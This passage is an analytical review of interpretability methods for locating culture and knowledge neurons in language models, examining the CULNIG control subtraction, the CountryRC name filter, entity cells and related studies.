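The subtraction also assumes that knowledge neurons don't contribute to the answer in the control prompt. But the control keeps the four options, and the model may have learned a good deal about them. If that knowledge helps it choose the original answer, the neurons that supply it score in both prompts, and the subtraction lowers their ranking. The control then discards knowledge neurons, the opposite error to keeping format neurons. The size of the error depends on how well the model can pick the right answer from the options alone.

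### Multiple choice without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested this on four open models, from the small Phi-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They deleted the questions from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, which contains exam questions in 57 subjects, and gave the models 5 to 25 solved examples that also lacked questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, accuracy was significantly higher than a majority baseline, which always picks the letter that is most often correct. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it got 58.5% right. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal which ending is correct.

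One possible explanation is that the models had memorised the test sets and could give the right letter even when the options contained no information. To test this, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but replaced the options with four copies of the correct answer, left them blank, or removed them. Accuracy beat the baseline only once, and barely, so memorisation seems to explain little. However, these prompts would not detect memorisation in a model that had seen the questions with the options in a different order.

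They also tested whether some options look right on their own by having the models judge one option at a time as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have compared the options. For example, an even number might stand out among three odd ones. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with single options.

Finally, the models may have inferred the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as showing the model the options alone, and there was moderate agreement between the two methods on which items were answered correctly. The researchers then checked 50 ARC items that Llama 2 had answered correctly using its own question. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the question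 Llama 2 had written, and 42% of these questions meant the same as the original.

These explanations differ in whether the control should remove the neurons involved. A neuron that responds to the style of a machine-written ending doesn't encode knowledge of the subject, so the control correctly removes it. But a model that reconstructs a science question and answers it probably uses many of the same facts as when it can read the question, and the control would penalize the neurons that supply those facts.

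### What newer models do with the options

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test on 12 models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. All of them scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Writing out the reasoning significantly improved accuracy in only 15 of 36 pairings of model and dataset, so the ability to answer without the question largely doesn't depend on written reasoning. This is relevant to CULNIG because its prompt tells the model to answer without any explanation.

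To see how the models chose, Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning on ARC by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones (spiders don't eat grass), noticed patterns, such as three options being non-renewable resources, or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question and chose correctly, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly.

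With the question restored, the models still recalled facts, eliminated options and used patterns in their reasoning on the same items. This suggests they use some of the same knowledge with and without the question. The evidence is indirect, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and Balepur and colleagues didn't examine neurons. The reasoning did pass their three checks, including one in which GPT-5 correctly identified a model's chosen option from its reasoning more than 90% of the time.

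A model could also favour the right option because it is more familiar. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, retrieved the five Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to each set of options and counted how many were closest to each option. Always choosing the most common option beat chance by 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points on four question sets with human-written wrong options. But in a broader collection of texts, correct answers weren't consistently more common than wrong ones. And when Gemma 4 31B or GPT-OSS-120B had written the wrong options, choosing the most common option gave results close to chance or below it. Little is lost if the control removes a neuron that only favours familiar words.

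### A BLEnD question with options from four countries

BLEnD should be harder to answer from the options alone than ARC or MMLU. One of its questions asks for the most popular sports team in the UK. The options are Esteghlal, LG Twins, Manchester United and Persija, which are the answers for Iran, South Korea, the UK and Indonesia.

In the control, a model can recognise all four teams, link each one to its country, and infer that the question was probably about popular teams. But even if it infers the topic correctly, it still has to guess which country the question was about. The same four options could go with the question about Iran, and A would then be correct. This is true of BLEnD in general, because Myung and colleagues removed questions that apply to only one country.

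Accuracy could still be somewhat above 25%, because some questions have a dummy option that isn't any country's answer. For the question about which meat people in the UK eat most, the options are chicken, duck, mutton and the dummy, tofu. A model can rule out tofu because the other three are meats, which leaves a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

Accuracy could also vary between countries, since models know some cultures much better than others. In the short-answer tests by Myung and colleagues, models got 79% right on average for the USA, but only 12% for Ethiopia when asked in Amharic. Without the question, a model might choose Manchester United because it is the most familiar team. That answer would be right if the question was about the UK, but wrong if it was about Iran, South Korea or Indonesia.

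Suppose one neuron supplies the fact that Manchester United is popular in the UK, and another supplies the fact that Esteghlal is popular in Iran. When the prompt includes the question, each neuron adds 0.20 to the probability of the correct letter, bringing it to 0.90. When the question is removed, the model leans towards Manchester United. The table applies CULNIG's weighting to these invented numbers.

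| Question about | Full prompt | Control | Subtracted score | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The UK | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.180 | 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.0825 | 0.0975 | 54% |
| Iran | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.180 | 0.15 × 0.04 = 0.0060 | 0.1740 | 97% |

The two neurons are equally useful for answering their questions, but the subtraction removes nearly half of one score and almost none of the other. If this pattern is common in BLEnD, CULNIG will tend to miss knowledge about the cultures that models have learned best. The pattern could also distort the search for culture-specific neurons, which compares each neuron's subtracted scores across countries. A neuron that helps equally with British and Iranian questions could appear more specific to Iran than to Britain.

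### How much knowledge the subtraction removes

Subtraction lowers a neuron's score according to how much the neuron affects the answer in the control, not how active it is there. A neuron may respond just as strongly to "Esteghlal" in both prompts, but if the model can use the link to Iran only when the question mentions Iran, the neuron barely affects the answer in the control. Its control score is then close to zero, so it keeps nearly all of its original score. Even the Manchester United neuron keeps more than half, because it contributes more to the correct answer when the question is present.

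This is a good defence of the control for BLEnD, where most options are right for one country and wrong for another. It is weaker for a dataset like ARC, where a model can often tell that an option is false whatever the question. CULNIG also keeps only a fixed share of the ranking, so a neuron that loses 46% of its score may fall below the cutoff while one that contributes less to the answer stays above it.

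Some loss is likely even if the model guesses no better than chance. Suppose a neuron helps a model recognise well-known foods and teams. In the control, the model gives its favourite option a probability of 0.61 and each of the others 0.13. The neuron raises the favourite by 0.09 and lowers each of the others by 0.03. If the favourite is the original answer a quarter of the time, the neuron's average effect on that answer is zero:

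0.25 × 0.09 − 0.75 × 0.03 = 0

But CULNIG multiplies each score by the probability of the original answer, so a right guess counts almost five times as much as a wrong one. The next table compares the resulting control score with a full-prompt score of 0.90 × 0.09 = 0.081, assuming the neuron affects the answer at only one token.

| Controls guessed right | Average control score | Share of full-prompt score removed |
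|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.011 | 13% |
| 55% | 0.028 | 35% |
| 100% | 0.055 | 68% |

So the loss is small if a model guesses at chance level, but it would be substantial if the model could guess BLEnD's answers as well as GPT-5 guessed ARC's.

The masking results for Gemma-3-12b-it suggest that the control didn't discard too many knowledge neurons. Masking the neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues selected with the control lowered BLEnD accuracy slightly more than masking those selected without it. This would be surprising if the control had removed many of the most important knowledge neurons. However, the set selected with the control was larger, so the extra neurons may have compensated for some of the lost ones.

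A more direct test would be to mask only the neurons that CULNIG selects without the control but rejects with it, and then ask the model short-answer questions, which have no options. If accuracy fell on cultural questions but not on other short-answer questions, the control must have discarded some cultural knowledge. If it fell on both, the rejected neurons probably have a more general role, such as reading the instruction.

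### Accuracy on the control prompts

The simplest check is to report how often the model picks the original answer in the control. Balepur and colleagues recommended in 2024 that researchers report this accuracy for multiple-choice benchmarks, as a stronger baseline than always picking the most common answer letter. In a neuron study, it would indicate how much the options alone help the model find the answer.

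The CULNIG paper doesn't report this figure, so we don't know how large the problem is for its six models. Calculating it would take almost no extra computation, because CULNIG already runs the model on every control prompt. With 12,701 controls, the standard error at chance level would be about 0.4 percentage points, or somewhat more because many controls are versions of the same question. An accuracy of 28% would therefore probably reflect clues in the options rather than chance.

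Researchers should also report accuracy for each country, because an overall figure could hide large differences. They should state how often the model gives no valid answer as well. In their 2025 experiments, Balepur and colleagues told the models to use "any strategy necessary". A more standard prompt slightly lowered the accuracy of Gemini and GPT-5 models when they reasoned without the question, mainly because they sometimes declined to choose. A low score can therefore result from a model declining to answer, even when it has some knowledge about the options.

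It would also help to compute the subtracted scores separately for questions that the model guesses right and wrong in the control. If CULNIG scores the original answer in both prompts, as seems likely, we would expect roughly this pattern:

| What the neuron does | Subtracted score when the guess is right | Subtracted score when the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Binds the chosen option to its letter | Low | High |
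| Supplies knowledge that the model can use without the question | Low | High |
| Supplies knowledge that the model can use only with the question | High | High |

Binding neurons fit this pattern because they support whichever letter the model chooses. Neurons that rank high in both groups are therefore the safest candidates for knowledge neurons. Those that rank high only after wrong guesses could be binding letters or supplying knowledge about the options. Short-answer questions could help distinguish these two roles.

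Lucky guesses would make this comparison less reliable. Researchers could filter out most of them by running each control four times, with the original answer under a different letter each time, and counting the control as correct only if the model picks that answer every time. A model guessing at random would do so for about one question in 256.

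## Neurons that respond to a country's name

Name detectors are neurons that respond to the words of a name without contributing knowledge about what it refers to. The content-free control can't remove them because deleting the question also deletes the country's name.

In the BLEnD question about the UK's most popular sports team, each option is a team from a different country. Suppose one neuron registers that the question is about the UK, and another supplies the fact that Manchester United is popular there. The model needs the first neuron to identify the country and the second to match a team to it. If losing either one lowers the probability of the correct letter by 0.10, both neurons score 0.10 on the full prompt and about zero on the control, so they remain tied after the control score is subtracted.

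Masking can't distinguish them either. If a model could no longer tell which country a BLEnD question was about, it would have to guess among answers from several countries, and its accuracy would fall towards 25%. Its scores on NormAd and WorldValuesBench would probably fall too, because those prompts also name a country. Its score on MRPC, the paraphrase test, would hardly change. Masking CULNIG's neurons in Gemma-3-12b-it produced much the same pattern.

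Naming a country can change a model's answer considerably. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, described everyday situations to three models, such as a guest handing over a wrapped present at a birthday party, and asked what the person concerned should do. Naming the country raised the share of free-form answers that fitted the local custom from 43.7% to 58.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 40.4% to 63.2% in Gemma-3-12B, and from 51.9% to 74.5% in Qwen-3.5-27B. A neuron that passes on the name could therefore get a high attribution score. The score may also depend on the country, because the models tended to follow the customs of English-speaking countries when no country was named, and naming the United States changed their internal state less than naming any other country. A neuron that detects "USA" would then contribute less than one that detects "Iran".

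### A reading test with countries as answers

To find name detectors, Yamamoto and colleagues had ChatGPT write CountryRC (Country Reading Comprehension), a set of 50 short passages, each with a question and a placeholder for the country's name. In one, Tom and his friends take a road trip across a country, and the question is which country Tom travelled across. Thirty passages mention one country, and the other 20 add a second as a distractor. For example, Matthew applies for internships in two countries but hears back from only one company. All four answer options are country names, and the passage always states the correct one.

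To answer a CountryRC problem, a model has to carry the country's name from the passage to the answer, but it doesn't need to know anything about the country. A name detector should score high on these problems, while a neuron that stores facts about Iranian food should score close to zero. CULNIG uses half of the problems to score neurons and removes those in the top 1%. If the 1% applies to the whole model, that is about 11,300 neurons in Gemma-3-12b-it, most of which were never candidates for the culture set. Yamamoto and colleagues tried several thresholds for the culture scores but kept this cutoff at 1%, so we don't know how much the results depend on it.

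The problems are very easy. In the 30 passages with one country, only one of the options appears in the text. Yamamoto and colleagues wrote the other 20 passages with a distractor, and in 19 of them the correct country is the last one mentioned. A model that always chose the last country in the passage would get 49 of the 50 right without reading the question.

CountryRC's simplicity helps to separate names from reading skills, but it also means a model may not need name detectors to solve the problems. The word "Iran" appears in both the passage and the options, so the model could match the two copies as it would match two copies of a made-up word. This wouldn't work on BLEnD, where the model has to get from "Iran" to "Esteghlal". A neuron that responds to "Iran" could therefore matter a lot on BLEnD but score low on CountryRC.

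The models' high accuracy may also distort the ranking. All six answered every test problem correctly before masking, probably with very high confidence. CULNIG's weighted scores shrink as the probability of the correct letter approaches 1, so a neuron that raises only that letter's logit scores about eight times as high when the probability is 0.90 as when it is 0.99. A few problems with lower confidence, perhaps because of a distractor, could therefore largely determine which neurons CULNIG removes.

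### Accuracy with and without the filter

Yamamoto and colleagues tested the filter by running CULNIG with and without it, then masking the neurons each version selected. Both versions included the content-free control. The table shows how many held-out CountryRC problems each model then got right, with the largest losses first.

| Model | Neurons selected without the filter | Neurons selected with the filter |
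|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 96% |
| Phi-4 | 0.13% | 100% |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 98.25% | 99.62% |
| Gemma-3-12b-it | 99.75% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 100% | 100% |

Llama and Phi-4 scored near zero, while guessing alone would give about 25%, so they had probably stopped giving usable answers. Yamamoto and colleagues instead take the scores as evidence that the filter removes name detectors.

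The damage seems to have gone beyond option letters. Two of the four CountryRC instructions label the options A to D and the other two label them 1 to 4, so with an accuracy of zero, Llama must have failed with both letters and numbers. It may have become unable to write any sensible text. When Qin and colleagues masked a few critical neurons, their Llama and DeepSeek models produced repeated backslashes. Or Llama may have recognised the country but written "Iran" where the prompt asked for "B", which would probably count as wrong.

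The other four models don't provide clear evidence of name detectors either. If the subtraction leaves name detectors in the set, masking the unfiltered neurons should make it harder for a model to recognise countries. Yet accuracy fell by less than 2 points in Falcon3-10B-Instruct, by a quarter of a point in Gemma-3-12b-it, and not at all in the other two. Perhaps these sets contained few name detectors, or the models could use others instead. The models may also have solved the problems by matching words.

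Yamamoto and colleagues report no other scores for the unfiltered sets. An MRPC score would be useful because the task doesn't depend on countries and the answer is just 0 or 1. If Llama's accuracy on MRPC also fell to near zero, that would mean the filter removes neurons with a much broader role than recognising countries.

Another test would be to rewrite CountryRC with colours instead of countries, so that Emma chooses between blue and green paint, and use the new problems as the filter. If Llama's accuracy on the original CountryRC also stayed near 96% with this filter, the neurons that caused the collapse would be ones that matter for reading-comprehension questions in general, since a neuron that detects country names would not help answer a question about paint.

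### How many neurons the filter removes

The number of neurons that the filter removes is another clue to what they do. The CULNIG paper doesn't report this number, but we can estimate it for every model by applying the thresholds to the model's MLP and attention neurons to count the candidates, then subtracting the final count.

The calculation assumes that each threshold applies to all of a model's MLP neurons together, or to all of its attention neurons together. Two other runs by Yamamoto and colleagues on the same model, each using a different alternative attribution score, are consistent with this assumption. Both ended with 8,151 neurons, just below the estimated 8,159 candidates.

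| Model | Estimated candidates | Left after the filter | Removed | Percentage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b-it | 8,159 | 8,087 | 72 | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-12b-it, no content-free control | 8,159 | 6,494 | 1,665 | 20.4% |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 14,348 | 14,273 | 75 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7,537 | 7,340 | 197 | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,981 | 4,268 | 713 | 14.3% |
| Phi-4 | 7,782 | 7,447 | 335 | 4.3% |
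| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 9,626 | 9,282 | 344 | 3.6% |

A random set of 8,159 neurons from Gemma-3-12b-it would include about 82 that rank in the top 1% on CountryRC. The filter removes only 72 of CULNIG's candidates, so after subtraction the candidates overlap with the top CountryRC neurons about as much as a random set would.

This comparison is rough because attention neurons could take up more than their share of the top 1%, which would lower the expected overlap for a set of mostly MLP neurons. The runs with higher MLP thresholds suggest that they may. Raising the threshold from 1% to 2% added 7,373 candidates, but the filter removed only about 34 more neurons. Raising it to 3% added another 7,373, and the filter removed about 29 more. At those rates, 72 is about twice what we would expect, so the filter may have removed a few dozen neurons in Gemma that have some connection to CountryRC.

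In Gemma-3-12b-it, CountryRC removes 1,665 neurons when there is no content-free control. Subtracting the control excludes at least 1,593 (96%) of them without CountryRC. The BLEnD controls contain no country name, so most of these neurons probably serve the task format.

The overlap is less complete in Llama, where the filter still removes about 713 neurons after the subtraction, roughly 14 times the number expected by chance. At least some of them must be essential for giving an answer, because masking them along with the rest of the set lowers accuracy on CountryRC from 96% to zero. However, the number of neurons removed doesn't predict how much masking them harms a model. The filter removes about as many neurons in Falcon3-10B-Instruct as in Phi-4, but masking them hardly affects Falcon and severely impairs Phi-4. A few critical neurons among Phi-4's 335 could be responsible.

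CountryRC also removes format neurons, including some that the content-free control missed. This improves the finished set, but it means we can't infer that a neuron responds to names just because CountryRC removed it.

CULNIG doesn't subtract a control from the CountryRC scores, which may also make the filter less sensitive to names. Neurons that help the model read the instruction or write a label can take up places in the top 1%, leaving fewer for name detectors. A detector for a single country is especially likely to be missed in the search for culture-general neurons, because it helps with only that country's problems, while a format neuron helps with all of them. Subtracting each neuron's score on the same problems without their passages would remove some of the format neurons from the top 1%.

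Another CULNIG run supports Yamamoto and colleagues' reading of the filter. They used NormAd instead of BLEnD to find culture neurons in Gemma-3-12b-it, with a control that blanked out only the country's name. Subtracting this control should cancel most of what doesn't depend on the name, so the candidates should include more neurons that respond to it. The run ended with 7,989 neurons. If the thresholds were the same, the filter removed about 170, more than twice as many as with BLEnD. This suggests that CountryRC detects some neurons that respond to names.

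### Scores on individual questions

A neuron's scores on individual questions are more direct evidence of what it responds to. In Yamamoto and colleagues' plots for Gemma-3-12b-it, the top culture-general neuron had a positive score on only 29% of the questions. The top Iran-specific neuron, in an early MLP layer, had a positive score on only 38% of the questions about Iran.

All the questions about Iran contain its name. A neuron that only detected the name and passed it on should help with most of them, so the 38% is evidence against a simple name detector. The 29% is similar evidence against a neuron that detects the mention of any country. Yamamoto and colleagues infer that the culture-general neurons encode particular concepts rather than a general signal that the question is about culture.

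The Iran neuron also scored high on questions about Azerbaijan, which a detector for the word "Iran" would not do. The top South Korean neuron scored high on questions about North Korea, but this is weaker evidence because both names contain the word "Korea".

A neuron that responds to a name in the same way every time can still have a positive score on only some questions, because the gradient depends on how the rest of the model uses the name. This could happen with a neuron that has an activation of 2.0 at every "Iran" token and affects the answer at no other token.

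| Question about Iran | Activation at "Iran" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name helps the model choose the right option | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| The model would choose the right option for any country | 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The name draws the model towards a stereotyped wrong option | 2.0 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

This neuron is a perfect name detector, but its score is positive on only one of the three questions. The problem is probably smaller in BLEnD than in this example, because BLEnD's wrong options are mostly other countries' answers and the name should usually help. A figure of 38% is still low for a name detector, but it doesn't rule one out.

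A neuron that responds to "Iran" only when certain other words are nearby, such as words for food, could also produce the same percentage. A neuron that responds to the names of several neighbouring countries could score high on questions about both Iran and Azerbaijan without storing any facts about either. The plots cover only a few neurons, all of which had passed the CountryRC filter, so they don't show what the removed neurons respond to.

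Plotting activations would be a better test than plotting attribution scores. Researchers could record the Iran neuron's activation at the word "Iran" in BLEnD questions, in CountryRC passages, and in unrelated sentences, such as one about the country's area. A simple name detector would respond about equally in all three. If the activation varied with the topic of the question, the neuron must depend on more than the name.

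### Names and contexts that the filter misses

Yamamoto and colleagues' CountryRC passages are about people who travel, work or study abroad, while the BLEnD questions that CULNIG uses to find neurons are about food, work-life and sport. A neuron that detects "Iran" only in questions about meals could score high on BLEnD and close to zero on CountryRC, so the filter would not remove it. Such neurons are plausible, since Geva and colleagues found that many MLP neurons respond to patterns broader than a single word.

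Grammar could also affect which neurons pass the filter. In BLEnD the country's name usually appears in a question about what people there do, while in CountryRC it appears in a story about one person. A neuron that responds to the name only in the first kind of sentence would pass.

CountryRC tests only the names of countries, not nationalities such as "Iranian", cities such as Tehran or foods such as kimchi. It would miss a neuron that responds to "Korean" but not to "South Korea". This matters less for BLEnD, whose questions normally use the country's name, than it would for a dataset that asks about "Korean weddings" or "a family in Seoul".

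Foods, teams and other culturally specific words appear in BLEnD's answer options. A neuron might respond to the Indonesian team Persija but affect the answer only when the question mentions Indonesia. Such a neuron keeps most of its score after the subtraction, and CountryRC gives no reason to remove it.

It is unclear whether a filter should remove these neurons. Linking Persija to Indonesia or kimchi to Korea takes some cultural knowledge, so a neuron that responds to these words may do more than detect a name. The same could be true of some neurons that CULNIG does remove, if they detect a country's name as the first step in retrieving the model's knowledge about that country.

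## When recognising a name is part of knowing the fact

A model has to recognise that a question is about Ireland before it can recall anything about Ireland, so a neuron could respond to the name and also help the model produce the facts.

Suppose a model knows that the capital of Ireland is Dublin, and masking a certain neuron makes that answer less likely. The neuron could be one of four kinds:

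- A string neuron responds to the characters "Ireland".
- An entity neuron responds to the country under any name, including "Éire".
- A fact neuron helps only with the fact that Ireland's capital is Dublin.
- An answer-word neuron makes the word "Dublin" more likely, whatever the question.

Three further questions can tell them apart. The table shows whether masking each neuron should also make the correct answer to each question less likely.

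| Neuron | What is the capital of Éire? (Dublin) | What currency does Ireland use? (euro) | Where was James Joyce born? (Dublin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | No | Yes | No |
| Entity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fact | Yes | No | No |
| Answer word | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the string neuron is clearly a name detector. The entity neuron also responds to the name, but it helps the model produce many facts, which makes it a knowledge neuron. CountryRC always uses a country's usual name, so both neurons could score equally high on it.

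A real neuron may not fit into just one row. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used language models to group the texts that activate a neuron most strongly by the concept they share. They found about five concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The same neuron could therefore respond to a country's name in one text and to something unrelated in another.

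### Entity cells

The best evidence for entity neurons comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person. Working mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, they looked for a cell for each of 200 well-known entities, including people, places and films.

Their prompts were phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded every MLP neuron's activation and converted it to z, the number of standard deviations above or below the neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts. They then ranked the neurons by how strongly and consistently they responded:

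stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The top neuron became the candidate cell for that entity. This method needs no question or correct answer, so it can't favour neurons that handle option letters. But Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can rank high just because its two z-values happen to be close. A neuron with z-values of 10 and 12 has a stability of 121, while one with weaker but nearly identical values of 3.00 and 3.01 has a stability of about 1,800.

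For 198 of the 200 entities, the top cell was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. The two exceptions were *Power* and *Saw*, titles that are also ordinary English words.

Yona and colleagues tested whether the cells matter for recall by multiplying the cells' activations by negative numbers. This goes further than masking, because it adds the opposite of a cell's usual output. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is its performance with an unfamiliar name. Multiplying the Obama cell's activation by −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a test of this kind, which required a substantial drop in recall for the matching entity without general damage to the model.

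They also tried to restore knowledge without the name. They replaced "Barack Obama" with "X" in a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", set the model's internal vector at X to an average over many entities, and activated the Obama cell. A trial succeeded if the first token of the correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

The model met this standard on 109 of 262 questions when the real name was in the prompt. On those 109, it succeeded 63.3% of the time with the right cell activated, but only 1.8% of the time with either another entity's cell or the average vector alone. The 63.3% is probably somewhat high, because Yona and colleagues tried nine activation strengths and kept the best one for each entity.

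The cells also seem to respond to more than one spelling. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top cell. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top cell, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. The scripts are the strongest evidence against a string neuron, since they share no characters. But Yona and colleagues give only one entity as an example of each kind of variation in this model.

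Some of the other cells look more like string neurons. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a top cell, and so do Troy and Helen of Troy. The method reads activations at the last token of a name, so a neuron that responds to the word "Madrid" would rank first for both the city and the club. But a shared last word doesn't always lead to a shared cell, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones.

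The results are much weaker in other model families. In the table, an entity passed the injection test if the correct answer's probability was at least 30% of its probability with the real name, and clearly beat both controls.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Entities that then passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
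| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four models other than Qwen, only 30% to 50% of alternative names led to the same cell. In OLMo, suppressing the Obama cell also affected recall about Trump. Instruction tuning doesn't seem to cause the differences between families, because the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell as the original for 190 of the 200 entities.

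### What a name filter could throw away

If a model has an entity cell for Spain, the cell should remain after the subtraction, like anything else that responds to the country's name. If the cell also helps the model copy the word "Spain" from a passage into an answer, CountryRC would then remove it. The final set of neurons for Spain would lack the one that gives the model access to much of what it knows about the country.

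The neuron may store few of these facts itself. Yona and colleagues think it points the model towards a representation of the entity, from which other parts of the network retrieve the details. Removing the neuron could be reasonable when looking for where the facts are stored, but it would be a mistake when looking for the neurons the model needs to answer.

We don't know how often CULNIG makes this mistake. Three of the eight countries that Yamamoto and colleagues examined individually are also among the 200 entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, Spain's cell passed the suppression test, but China's and Mexico's failed. CountryRC removes the largest share of the candidates in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also one of the models with the least evidence for entity cells, so most of the neurons removed there may well have another function.

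An injection test could help settle this. Researchers could take a neuron that CountryRC removed from the Spanish set, replace "Spain" with "X" in several BLEnD questions, and activate the neuron at X. If the model then gave answers about food, work and sport that fit Spain, the filter would have discarded a neuron that helps the model access its knowledge of Spain.

### Knowledge or patterns of word use

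Niu and colleagues question whether even fact neurons hold knowledge. They argue that MLP neurons store patterns in how words occur together, which they call "token expression patterns". Part of their evidence is the BERT neuron shared by "these" and "those", a good example of an answer-word neuron.

Masking this neuron also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, which fits a neuron for grammatical number. But it lowered the probability of "scattered" too, which a grammatical rule wouldn't treat as plural. "Scattered" can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but appears more often with plurals, so the neuron seems to follow how often words appear together.

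Editing the neurons also had little effect on BERT's choices, changing its preference between a correct and an incorrect determiner in at most 5.2% of cases. For factual questions, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

They then examined ROME, a method that changes a fact by rewriting MLP weights. After they used it to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". Yet it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". On three types of fact, the edits worked at least 96% of the time for the original wording in both GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, but much less often for reversed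 sentences or synonyms.

These results are a good reason not to treat a neuron as a self-contained record of a fact. But the neuron may still help produce the fact, and here a "knowledge neuron" is any neuron that does. A model might also learn "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as separate associations. Editing one would then leave the other intact, even if both count as knowledge.

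Yona and colleagues don't discuss this critique, but their results bear on it. If the same cell responds to "Paris" in several scripts, it must have learned more than which words tend to appear near the English word. The injection test is less conclusive. Activating the Obama cell might make "Michelle" more likely because the two names often appear together, and the answer only has to start with one of the five most likely tokens. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that such priming could affect their scores. Asking the same model where X was born would help, because a cell that supports knowledge should make "Hawaii" a more likely answer than "Michelle".

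### Where culture neurons lie

Studies also disagree about which layers contain culture neurons. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that they are mainly in the upper layers. Yamamoto and colleagues find them in early to middle layers, and suspect that the upper-layer neurons respond to patterns of tokens typical of a culture.

CAPE, the method behind the upper-layer result, records how often each MLP neuron has a positive activation on texts from six cultures. It converts these six frequencies into shares p that sum to 1, and computes their entropy:

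entropy = −Σ p × ln p

A neuron that is equally active for all six cultures has an entropy of 1.79. A neuron that is active on 20% of tokens in Persian texts and 1% of tokens in texts from each of the other five cultures has an entropy of 0.82. CAPE selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

The texts for each culture are tied to a language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian or Persian. To separate culture from language, the researchers used the same measure on Wikipedia text to find language neurons, then removed these from the culture set. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking only the remaining neurons worsened the model's predictions of cultural texts 76.3% as much as masking all the culture neurons did.

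This is evidence that the remaining neurons do more than identify a language. But the cultural texts include idioms, slang and dialects, which are rarer in Wikipedia. A neuron that responds to informal Persian could therefore be misclassified as a neuron for Persian culture.

The two methods differ in almost every respect:

| | CAPE | CULNIG |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four without instruction tuning | Six with instruction tuning |
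| Neurons | MLP only | MLP and attention |
| Score | How often the activation is positive | Activation times gradient |
| Texts used for selection | Cultural texts in six languages | English multiple-choice questions |
| Test of masking | Prediction of cultural texts | Mainly accuracy on questions |
| Main location | Upper layers | Early to middle layers |

Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce the CAPE results in Gemma-3-12b-it and leave the discrepancy for future work. They also object that CAPE counts activations at every token. Nearly every word in a Persian text is Persian, but only a few may concern Persian culture, so counting at every token suits languages better than cultures.

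To explain the difference in layers, they cite research suggesting that models convert text in any language into a shared representation in the early layers, process its meaning in the middle, and convert it back into a specific language near the end. If so, both findings could be correct. Masking upper-layer neurons could make it harder to predict the next word of a Persian proverb while barely affecting an English question whose answer is just the letter C. Running both methods and both masking tests on the same model and texts would show how much of the dispute comes from differences in measurement.

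The location of CULNIG's neurons doesn't prove that they hold cultural content either. Entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are also in early layers, so some of CULNIG's early neurons could mainly recognise what a question is about.

### Separating names from cultural content

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to separate names from content, because their features tend to have fewer meanings than neurons. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used statements about 22 countries and selected the features whose activation was most informative about which country a statement described. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, features in the first 16 layers mostly marked words such as "Indian", while features in the last nine captured topics such as cuisine and institutions.

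Some features clearly responded to more than names. One responded to olives and olive oil and was common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Another responded to tea and was active for 18 of the 22 countries. These descriptions come from an automated tool, so they may miss other things the features respond to.

This ordering doesn't establish that cultural information is stored in the upper layers, because Khanuja and colleagues studied the vectors that pass between layers, which accumulate the output of all earlier layers. A feature for Indian food in layer 35 shows that the information is present there, but the neurons that supplied it could be in much earlier layers.

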